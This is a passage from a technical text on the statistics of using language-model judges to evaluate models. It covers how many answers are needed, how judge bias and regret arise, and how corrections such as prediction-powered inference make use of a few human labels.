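Suppose two models differ in average quality by 0.2 standard deviations, and a judge scores n answers from each. Put the judge's scores on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation with quality. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with which model wrote an answer, the gap between the average scores will be about r times the true gap. Its standard error is √(2/n). The better model comes out ahead 95% of the time when the visible gap is 1.645 standard errors wide, which gives

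n = 2 × (1.645 / (r × gap))²

With perfect scores, this is about 135 answers per model. With r = 0.4 it is about 850, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/r². For other gaps and correlations, the number of answers per model is:

| Correlation with quality | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 540 | 135 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 850 | 210 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 1,500 | 380 | 60 |
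| 0.4 | 3,400 | 850 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 13,500 | 3,400 | 540 |

These numbers are for putting the models in the right order. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level when the gap is 0.2, you need about 390 answers per model with perfect scores and about 2,450 with r = 0.4.

The r in the formula is the correlation with quality itself, so using a raw correlation with noisy labels overstates how many answers the judge needs. The worked example's judge had a rho of 0.48, or about 0.62 after correction for attenuation. With the corrected value, it would need about 350 answers per model to order two models with a gap of 0.2, while the raw value gives 590. Human labels are also imperfect, and if one rater's reliability is 0.6, ordering the same two models takes about 225 labels per model. Roughly four scores from a judge with r = 0.4 therefore give as much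 information as one human label, so the judge is still cheaper if a score costs a few cents.

Giving both models the same tasks further reduces the number of answers needed, because a task's difficulty affects both models' scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, so comparing models on the same prompts would take about a quarter as many answers as comparing them on different prompts.

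*Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reached the same optimistic conclusion by simulation. It found that even an evaluator with a low correlation can rank models with high confidence from a few hundred examples, and that modestly larger test sets make up for a lower correlation. Its estimates also matched the results observed on RoSE, a dataset of human-rated summaries. But the simulation describes an evaluator by its correlation with human judgment, so the conclusion holds only if the evaluator's errors don't favour particular models. A few hundred examples are also enough only when the gap between models is reasonably large. At r = 0.4, 300 answers per model are enough for a gap of about 0.34, but not for one of 0.2.

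### What a small bias does

Take the same two models and the judge with r = 0.4. The true gap of 0.2 appears in its average scores as 0.08. Now suppose the judge also likes the style of the worse model and gives its answers an extra 0.1 on average, a tenth of the standard deviation of its scores. The worse model is now ahead by 0.02. This is how often the judge would choose it:

| Answers per model | No bias | Bias of 0.1 |
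|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 67% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Without the bias, more answers make the right choice more certain. With it, they make the wrong choice more certain. (If the two models were equally good, the same bias would eventually produce a significant difference where none exists.)

An item-level correlation can't reveal this problem. If the validation sample contains only one model's answers, the bias adds the same amount to every score, and the correlation doesn't change. If it contains equal numbers of answers from both models, the bias lowers the pooled correlation from 0.402 to 0.397. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.09, so the change is too small to detect. Even a bias of half a standard deviation would lower it only to 0.37.

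A higher correlation gives some protection against bias, because more of the true gap shows up in the scores. In the long run, the judge chooses the worse model if its bias towards that model is larger than r times the gap. With r = 0.8, the gap of 0.2 appears as 0.16, and a bias of 0.1 is too small to reverse it. A gap of 0.1 would appear as only 0.08, and the same judge would choose the worse model. So no single correlation is high enough for every choice between models, because the correlation needed depends on the bias and on how close the models are.

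### How large the bias is in practice

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how often several older metrics would pick the wrong translation system because of bias, meaning even with unlimited test data. Across 1,324 pairs of systems, BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using a language model's internal representations, disagreed with the human order on 10.2% of the pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this, random variation in the metric's scores for 1.3, and noise in the human labels for the rest. For BLEU, bias accounted for 12.7 of 14.1 points. A larger test set would therefore have helped very little.

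A biased evaluator can still be better than a small number of human labels, because the average of so few labels varies a lot, even though it is right in the long run. Wei and Jia estimate that BERTScore ordered translation systems as accurately as 600 human judgments per system would. Their estimate assumes that the human raters, who included crowdworkers, were unbiased. Experts and crowdworkers can rank systems differently, so the number might be lower than 600 if expert labels were the standard.

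Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, looked at bias system by system. They studied XCOMET, the best metric in the 2023 translation competition, on 15 Chinese–English systems. Its correlation with expert scores on single segments was 0.65, which is high for this task. They fitted one rising curve that converts XCOMET scores into expected human scores, using all the systems together. For each system, they then calculated

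expected deviation = average converted score − average human score

A positive deviation means that the metric overrates the system. The human scores are negative because experts subtract points for errors. The deviations ranged from −0.82 for Lan-BridgeMT, which experts rated highest, to 2.00 for NLLB-Greedy, which they rated lowest. The difference of 2.82 points is the metric's system dependence, which is large given that the systems' human averages span only 4.5 points.

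However, an unbiased but noisy metric would produce part of this pattern, because the best conversion of its scores to human scores pulls every system towards the overall average. With a correlation of 0.65, a converted score keeps about 0.65², or 42%, of a system's distance from that average. NLLB-Greedy is 2.4 points below the average, so noise alone would make it look overrated by about 1.4 points. Von Däniken and colleagues checked their results by splitting the ratings of single systems, but that check can't detect this effect because both halves come from the same system and so don't differ in quality.

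The pull towards the average shrinks gaps without reversing them, so reversals are better evidence of bias. XCOMET put 10 of the 105 pairs of systems in the wrong order. In one of these, experts preferred Lan-BridgeMT to a GPT-4 system by 0.205 points. XCOMET underrated both, but Lan-BridgeMT by 0.326 points more, so it ranked the GPT-4 system first. Some of the smaller reversals could be due to chance, since the human averages have sampling errors too.

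Current language-model judges differ greatly in this respect. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five of them judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where a user had already voted for one answer in each pair. The answers came from nine systems. On 23 pairs of systems, users had preferred one system in at least 60% of the comparisons. For these, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 votes or verdicts, and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the system that users preferred overall. The last column of this table counts the pairs for which no tested size was enough:

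| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs without a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

The top two judges support the optimistic case. Their agreement with single votes is only "fair" on the usual scale, yet 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna found a significant difference for 14 pairs on which users also had a significant preference, but chose the users' favourite in only seven. Noise alone would rarely produce so many significant results in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly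 than human voters did.

In this study, the judges with higher item-level agreement also ranked the systems better. It would still have been hard to use agreement to predict ranking quality in advance, because a kappa of 0.27 went with a tau of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.22 with a tau of 0.67. With nine systems, these tau values are also uncertain. Han and Kim found that randomly placed errors could have produced every judge's tau. The human votes measure what Arena users like, so a judge that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

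Repeating the comparison with a second judge is a weak substitute for human labels. Han and Kim tried accepting a conclusion only when GPT-6 Luna and another judge agreed on it. This removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left only eight of 23 comparisons with a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one they both got wrong. Judges can also disagree about which model is best. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three models took first place on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges scored the answers. One of them, Qwen, tied for first when it was the judge, although the five judges together ranked it last.

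### The cost of a wrong choice

A count of reversals gives every mistake the same weight, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models does little harm. Someone who used XCOMET to choose the best of the 15 translation systems would have picked the GPT-4 system, which was 0.2 points worse than Lan-BridgeMT. This difference is the regret, the real quality of the best available option minus that of the option chosen using the judge.

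Viola examines how much regret a published correlation leaves possible, for two kinds of decision. In routing, the judge picks a model separately for each task. In deployment, it picks the one model with the highest average score, and that model then does every task. The two decisions depend on different parts of a judge's scores, as two small examples from the paper show. Each has two models, A and B, with real success rates from 0 to 1:

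| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example: A's real success rate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| First example: B's real success rate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First example: judge's score for A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First example: judge's score for B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Second example: A's real success rate | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second example: B's real success rate | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Second example: judge's score for A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
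| Second example: judge's score for B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the first example, the judge scores the better model higher on both tasks, so the routing regret is zero. But its average score is higher for B, whose real average is lower, so deploying B loses 0.05. In the second example, the judge scores B higher on task 1, and routing that task to B loses the full 1.0, for a routing regret of 0.5 per task. Its average score is still higher for A, so deploying A loses nothing.

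The pooled Pearson correlation between judge scores and real success rates is nearly the same in the first example (0.56) and the second (0.54), although each judge fails at the decision the other gets right. Viola uses these examples and two more tables to prove that no single statistic can track both kinds of regret.

### What a correlation guarantees

For any published correlation, Viola gives the largest regret that a judge with that correlation could cause, which occurs when its errors fall in the most damaging places. This upper limit is the guarantee. The main results are for routing.

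A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose K models do T tasks, with real outcomes between 0 and 1. Even after the best straight-line rescaling of the judge's scores, a share 1 − r² of the real outcomes' squared variation remains as squared error. The total variation is at most KT/4, so the errors have a budget of at most

(1 − r²) × KT/4

To make the judge choose a model that is worse by g on some task, the errors must bring that model's score level with the best one's. The cheapest way is to raise one by g/2 and lower the other by g/2, which costs 2 × (g/2)², or g²/2. Doing this on every task costs T × g²/2. The budget allows it only if

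g ≤ √(K × (1 − r²) / 2)

With five models and r = 0.9, the upper limit on regret is 0.69. Viola's sharper analysis puts the worst possible regret between 0.55 and 0.62, which is still more than half the scale.

The budget grows with the number of models, but fooling the judge on a task takes only two altered scores. More candidates therefore make the same correlation less reassuring. The exact result is that a correlation guarantees nothing at all about routing unless

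1 − r² < 2.92 / K

At r = 0.9, the left side is 0.19, which allows at most 15 models. The condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, and the exact limit is 14. From 15 models on, a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with choosing a useless model on practically every task when a perfect one is available. These are the values for some smaller numbers of models:

| Models | Guarantees nothing at or below | Guarantees a regret of at most 0.05 from about |
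|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.99935 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.99949 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.99975 |

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will pick the best model either. AlpacaEval has a rho of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models, but an evaluator that ranked the 14th-best model first and left the other 37 in the correct order would also have a rho of 0.98.

Viola compares the correlation with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a statistic that robotics researchers use to check whether a simulator ranks robot-control programs as real trials do. Each model's value on a task is the largest real gap between it and any other model that the judge puts on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is no such model. The MMRV is the average of these values over all models and tasks.

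In the second example above, the judge reverses the two models on task 1, where the real gap is 1. Both models get a value of 1 on that task and 0 on task 2, so the MMRV is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, compared with 0 in the first example.

If the judge has a single favourite on every task, the routing regret can't exceed K/2 times the MMRV, because a wrong choice with a loss of g adds at least g to the total twice, once for the best model and once for the chosen one. In the second example, the bound is 2/2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the actual regret. With five models, an MMRV of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most 0.05, while a correlation must be at least about 0.9995 to guarantee the same. The correlation does worse because small errors count for little when squared. Reversing two models that differ by 0.1 uses up only 0.005 of the squared-error budget but lowers quality by 0.1.

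The MMRV is a weak guide to deployment because it compares models only within tasks. WorldGym, a simulator that tested three robot programs on 17 tasks, is an extreme example. Given the real outcomes, an evaluator with a perfect MMRV of 0 could choose a program whose average success rate is 0.52 below the best one's. The simulator's pooled correlation of 0.785, combined with the same outcomes, guarantees zero deployment regret. A correlation can therefore support a choice of one model when readers also have the table of outcomes behind it. Viola had both tables for 11 published validations. The correlation guaranteed a deployment regret of at most 0.05 in two of them, and a routing regret of at most 0.05 in none.

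### Worst case and expected case

By the worst-case analysis, a correlation of 0.9 over 15 candidates guarantees nothing. By the usual statistical analysis, the same correlation is excellent. Suppose the models' true averages and the judge's averages are jointly normal, with a model-level correlation R, and someone deploys the model with the highest judge score. Then

expected regret = (1 − R) × (expected lead of the best of K models over the average model)

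In standard deviations of quality between models, this gives:

| Models | R = 0.6 | R = 0.9 | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1.74 |

With 15 models and R = 0.9, using the judge to choose a model gives 90% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would give. Brogden proved in 1949, for tests used in hiring, that the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation.

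Both analyses are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the judge's errors. The expected case is the average result if the errors fall on good and bad models alike, while the worst case is what remains possible if nobody knows where they fall. Viola compares the two using random errors on nine published tables of outcomes. The correlation's worst-case bound was 31 times the average routing regret when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.08, and 180 times when it was 0.01. This ratio grows as the judge improves because small random errors rarely reverse the order of clearly different models.

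Real evaluators usually do much better than the worst case, but not always. The rule-based web-agent checker from the previous section had a correlation of 0.931. Given the real outcomes, that correlation allowed a deployment regret of up to 0.155, and the checker's choice had a regret of 0.125. A GPT-4o judge of the same agents had a correlation of 0.965 and the same maximum regret, but its choice had zero regret.

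The expected case is a reasonable guide for frequent, reversible choices, such as which of several training runs to continue, provided that past comparisons with human labels came from similar models. An occasional loss is acceptable in such choices if the average result is good. The expected case is a poor guide when the judge belongs to the same family as one of the candidates, or when a developer has trained a candidate to score well with that judge. The judge's errors are then likely to favour that candidate, so treating them as random would overrate it. A company choosing one model for medical advice should also consider more than the average, because it makes the choice once and patients bear the loss if the choice is bad.

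Worst-case bounds apply only to the models and tasks in the published tables. Viola tested whether they still held a year later, using translation metrics that appeared in consecutive years of the WMT competition. A metric's MMRV bound from one year was at least as large as its routing regret the next year in 39 of 55 cases. The looser bound from the correlation held in 53 cases.

### What to measure before choosing

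The most useful data for choosing one model are the average human label and the average judge score for each candidate on the same tasks. These averages show which model the judge would choose and how far that model's average human label falls below the best candidate's, which is the deployment regret. They also bound the regret when only some of the candidates are considered. Viola proves that the worst regret over all subsets of the candidates equals the largest gap in average human label between any two models that the judge's averages put in the wrong order.

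For XCOMET and the 15 translation systems, the largest such gap is between ONLINE-M and NLLB-Greedy. Someone using XCOMET to choose between those two would lose 1.14 points, compared with 0.2 when choosing from all 15. In one comparison of a robot simulator with real trials, the simulator picked the best of six programs, but someone using it to choose between only two of them could lose 0.36 in success rate. A judge that finds the overall winner may therefore still be unreliable for someone who can't use the winner.

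The smaller the gap between models, the more accurate the evaluation must be to choose between them. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from an annotator who scores every translation without noise. The five best Chinese–English systems in the 2019 competition were less than three points apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* says metrics most need to improve at detecting small differences between systems. When the leading models are this close, choosing the wrong one loses little quality, and price or speed may be a better reason to prefer one.

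Researchers also need the judge's errors for each model. They can find these by plotting the models' average judge scores against their average human labels and measuring how far each model lies from the fitted line. A judge that compresses the scale makes the line flatter, which doesn't harm the ranking. The judge favours a model that lies well above the line. For judges that pick the winner from a pair of answers, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar statistical method. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference in their abilities, by adding a term for each judge's affinity for each model. Without human labels, however, this method can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because the fit attributes that preference to the model's ability.

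For the judge with r = 0.4, measuring the difference in bias between two models to within ±0.1 takes about 650 human-labelled answers per model. Using human labels directly to order two models that are 0.2 standard deviations apart takes only about 135 perfect labels per model, or 225 from a single rater with a reliability of 0.6. For one comparison, direct human labelling therefore takes fewer labels than measuring a weak judge's bias. With r = 0.9, the bias measurement takes about 150 labels per model, and it can save labels overall if researchers reuse the judge for many comparisons among the same models.

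## Using a few human labels to correct the judge

The same human labels can both measure a judge's bias and be used directly to compare models. After checking the judge, researchers can keep the labels in the final calculation and use the judge's scores to make the result more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this as changing the judge from a substitute for human ratings into an auxiliary source of data.

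### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for an average. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 of a model's answers from 1 to 5, and people grade 100 of them:

1. Average the judge's scores over all 1,000 answers. Say this gives 3.9.
2. On the 100 labelled answers, subtract the judge's score from the human grade and average the differences. If people average 3.4 and the judge 3.8, this gives −0.4.
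3. Add the two numbers. The corrected average is 3.5.

On the labelled answers, the judge's average score is 3.8 and the human average is 3.4, so the judge scores 0.4 points too high. The second step removes this bias even if its cause is unknown. The corrected estimate is 3.5, which is 0.1 above the human average, because the judge's average for the whole collection is 3.9. This suggests that the labelled answers happened to be slightly worse than the rest.

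The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers whose average the researcher wants to know. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the judge's average error on those may be quite different from its average error on the rest. The correction also moves the result towards the labellers' grades. If SummEval's crowdworkers were the labellers, the correction would reproduce their average ratings, which were useless for ranking systems.

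To compare two models, researchers correct the judge's average score for each model using human labels for that model's own answers, which removes any favouritism towards one of them. Arawjo demonstrates this with simulated scores for two versions of a tool that writes feedback. The plainer version was 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge rewarded length, and its average score over 60 items was 0.08 points lower for the plainer version. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plainer version was an estimated 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the labels, an intraclass correlation of 0.83, did not reveal this bias.

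PPI corrects the judge's average score but not its individual scores, so it doesn't help pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

### What the judge's scores are worth

The correction also has sampling error, since it comes from only 100 answers. If human grades and judge scores are equally spread out, PPI is more precise than the human average alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.48, so PPI would be slightly less precise than the human average alone.

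A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on labelled items + λ × (judge average on all items − judge average on labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the correlation times the ratio of the human grades' standard deviation to the judge's. If the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.48, the estimate above becomes 3.4 + 0.48 × 0.1, or about 3.45.

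With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. Its precision can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. For n labelled items among N scored ones and a correlation of r,

effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

With 100 labelled items, this gives:

| Correlation | 200 items scored | 1,000 items scored | Unlimited items scored |
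|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 113 | 126 | 130 |
| 0.63 | 125 | 156 | 166 |
| 0.80 | 147 | 236 | 278 |
| 0.90 | 168 | 369 | 526 |

Scoring more items with the judge helps less and less, because only the human labels measure the part of quality that the judge misses. However many items the judge scores, n human labels give at most the precision that n / (1 − r²) labels would give without the judge.

Here r is Pearson's correlation with the human labels, uncorrected for attenuation, because noise in the labels also makes their average less certain. If two models answer the same prompts, r is the correlation between the differences in human grade and the differences in judge score. In Landesberg's data, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27 within prompts, so 100 labelled prompts among 1,000 would be worth about 107 instead of 125.

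### False findings from uncorrected scores

Arawjo also tested what happens when researchers skip the correction. The simulated groups had the same average human grade, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. Arawjo generated judge scores by adding noise and bias to the grades. The noise ranged from almost nothing to far more than the spread of the grades, and the bias could favour one group by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The number of items and the number of human labels also varied. Arawjo ran each of nine common significance tests on 2,046 such scenarios, repeating each scenario 200 times.

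Tests at the 5% level on the raw judge scores found a false difference 15% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the test. With PPI, the average rate was 4.4% to 5.3%, and the rate in the worst scenario was 12.5%.

High agreement between the judge and people did not prevent false positives. On five-point scales, false positives were most common when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90, and they returned to the normal rate only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, they became steadily more common as Pearson's correlation increased. For right-or-wrong labels, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but a heavily biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

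The reason is that high agreement means little noise, and a bias of a given size is easier to detect when there is less noise. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human grades plus random noise, and it adds 0.3 standard deviations to one of two equally good groups of 200 answers. An ordinary t-test will then report a false difference this often:

| Correlation with human grades | False positives |
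|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 77% |

On graded scales, the risk falls again near perfect agreement, probably because rounding removes a bias of less than half a grade when there is hardly any noise.

The simulations show that high agreement can't justify testing the raw scores. A judge with an agreement of 0.85 isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with 0.50, because the peak appears when bias stays fixed while noise shrinks, and a better judge may well have less of both.

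Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Trained raters had graded 860 essays by English learners, and the average grades for four topics were almost equal, between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays. On 30 essays per topic, the models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. Yet a test on the models' scores for all the essays gave p = 0.0002, and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ, mainly because the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points. Correcting the scores with the 30 human labels per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test showed a difference in 5% of the draws.

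### Corrected rank tests

Researchers often compare coarse grades with rank tests, which use only the order of the scores. PPI doesn't apply to these directly, because an item's rank depends on all the other items in the sample. Arawjo's solution is to correct a probability instead. For the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two separate groups A and B, it is

P(A scores higher than B) + ½ × P(A and B tie)

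where A and B stand for one random item from each group. The value is 0.5 if neither group tends to score higher. Anyone can calculate it for any subset of the items, so it can replace each average in the PPI++ formula. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired scores, such as two models' answers to the same prompts. Its equivalent is the probability that the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive, again counting ties as half. Arawjo also corrected the Kruskal–Wallis and Friedman tests, which compare three or more groups.

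For the Mann–Whitney and Wilcoxon tests, the effective-sample formula uses a rank correlation instead of Pearson's. The formula then gives an upper bound on the effective sample size, because the gain shrinks somewhat as the true difference grows.

Some corrected tests depend more than others on the items to label being chosen at random. When Arawjo simulated labellers who chose items non-randomly, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test still had average false-positive rates near 5%. The Friedman test averaged 6%, but reached 59% in its worst scenario.

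### Cut-offs for saving labels

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and people (a correlation of about 0.63), and advises against using a judge below 0.2 (about 0.45). These thresholds come from another set of simulations, with 1,000 scored items and between 15 and 200 human labels. At a squared correlation of 0.4, each human label combined with the judge was worth 1.57 labels used alone on average, and at least 1.36. At 0.2, the smallest gain was only 6%.

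These cut-offs indicate whether a judge saves enough human labels to be worth using. A judge that meets them can still give untrustworthy scores, so even one with a correlation far above 0.4 needs the correction. The corrected result is valid at any correlation, but with a useless judge it is only about as precise as the human labels alone.

Whether the saving in labels is worthwhile depends on how much money and work the judge requires. In the worked example, the judge has a squared correlation of 0.23, which makes 100 labels as informative as 126. That is worthwhile if the judge already exists and is cheap to run, but not if someone has to spend a week writing its instructions. Arawjo points out that even with a squared correlation of 0.4, combining 30 labels with 300 judge scores per model adds the equivalent of only about 17 labels. Labelling 17 more answers by hand may be simpler.

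Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, such as per model, and sets 15 as the minimum. With so few labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable, and PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone. Arawjo's software therefore resamples the labels to check how consistently λ comes out large. It then blends that result with the usual estimate of λ, weighting the two equally at 20 labels, and widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

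Thirty labels are also too few to show whether a judge meets the cut-offs. An observed correlation of 0.63 on 30 items has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.81, so the squared correlation could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.65. If the judge happens to match all 30 labels exactly, PPI treats it as perfect. To prevent this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per condition, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low. (All of this assumes that nobody tuned the judge on the labelled items.)

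### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on these savings for right-or-wrong labels. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5. Adding the judge's scores then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, however many answers the judge scores.

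If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, a judge that approves every answer is correct 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that rejects five of the ten wrong answers and five right ones is also correct 90% of the time. Its squared correlation is 0.20, so it makes each human label worth at most 1.25 labels. The most informative judge with 90% accuracy rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Its squared correlation is 0.44, so it makes each human label worth at most 1.8 labels.

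Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong labels and verdicts, no unbiased method using only these data is more precise than PPI with the best weight, so a more sophisticated correction can't get around the limit. They also calculate the largest possible saving in human labels on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

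The limit is less restrictive when judging is easier than answering. With PPI, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be as useful as up to four times as many. Dorner and colleagues suggest that sampling separately from different kinds of items could also help a little. For graded labels, the simplest approach is to measure the correlation and put it into the effective-sample formula.

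### Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

Medical researchers have long used another correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers that it approves, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges:

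true share right = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the paper's main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it approves 60% of a model's answers, the corrected share of right answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The judge overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any model that is right more often than that.

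Unlike PPI, the sensitivity–specificity correction allows the labelled answers to have a different share of right answers from the answers under evaluation. Suppose 25% of the answers in a reused labelled set are right, compared with 50% in the new set. The judge approves 45% of the old answers, which is 20 percentage points too many, and 60% of the new ones. PPI subtracts the 20 points and estimates 40%, while the sensitivity–specificity correction gives the true 50%.

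If the labelled answers are a random sample of the new ones, PPI is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it is more precise in large samples. With Lee and colleagues' example judge, a true share of 50%, 100 human labels and unlimited judge scores, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
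|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±12.7 |
| PPI | ±8.5 |
| PPI with the best weight | ±7.7 |

Here the sensitivity–specificity correction does worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to do better. Even at 0.9, it helps only when the true share of right answers is between 17% and 83%, and many strong models score above that range.

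Reusing old labels also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested one judge on biology questions and found that the divisor in the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. One comparison that shared labels between these two models confidently put the worse model ahead. A small divisor also magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals had close to 95% coverage when each model had its own labels. Labelling only one model's answers to save money is therefore risky unless someone has first checked that the judge's error rates are similar for both.

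### How many answers people should review

Kim turns the effective-sample formula around to plan a study. A researcher first decides how many human labels the study would need without a judge. If that target is T, and the judge will score N items, the number that people must label is

n = T × (1 − r²) / (1 − r² × T / N)

To match the precision of 200 human labels when the squared correlation is 0.70, people need to label 65 items if there are 2,000 judge scores, and 60 if the judge scores are unlimited. With the worked example's correlation of 0.48 (0.23 squared) and 2,000 judge scores, they would need to label about 158.

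People can label more items of the kinds that the judge scores less accurately, as long as they choose at random within each kind and the analysis weights the items accordingly. Kim gives an example with 500 items of one kind, where the squared correlation is 0.8, and 500 of another, where it is 0.3. Reaching an effective sample of 200 takes at least 94 labels, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Labelling the same share of both would take about 101, which is only slightly more. A bad split can take many more labels, such as 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second, 195 in total, for the same precision.

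The plan depends on a correlation that researchers have to guess or estimate from a pilot study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leaves too few human labels. If the 65 labels above were based on a squared correlation of 0.70 and the real value is 0.40, they are equivalent to about 106 labels instead of 200. A 40-item pilot that finds a squared correlation of 0.70 is compatible with needing anywhere from about 37 to 104 labels. Researchers can reduce this risk by recalculating after collecting the first labels.

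## How much correlation is enough for a training signal

A judge's errors affect only the scores when it evaluates a model, but in training they also affect the outputs. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them. The validation sample came from the model before training, so it becomes a worse guide to the judge's errors as training goes on.

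### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-k selection, a model writes k answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This is the simplest way to optimise against a judge, because the model doesn't change.

As in the choice between models, the gain is proportional to the correlation, r, if the judge's scores and the answers' quality are jointly normal. With both measured in standard deviations,

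real gain = r × apparent gain

The apparent gain is the average score of the selected answer, which is 1.77 for k = 16. With r = 0.48, the real gain is 0.48 × 1.77, or 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a judge with such a modest correlation. (The r here is the correlation among answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data it was 0.27 instead of the pooled 0.47, and the gain would be only about half a standard deviation.)

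This formula, under which choosing from more answers always helps, assumes that quality rises in a straight line with score, even at the highest scores. A validation sample contains few answers with such scores to test this. Best-of-100 selection relies on roughly the top 1% of scores, and a sample of 100 answers has about one of those.

Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a flaw, such as an invented source, that the judge mistakes for a strength. The judge scores these answers above all others, although their real quality is 3 standard deviations below average. It scores the other 99% as before.

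| Answers per prompt | Chance that at least one is flawed | Real gain without the flaw | Real gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.20 | −1.46 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.56 | −3.00 |

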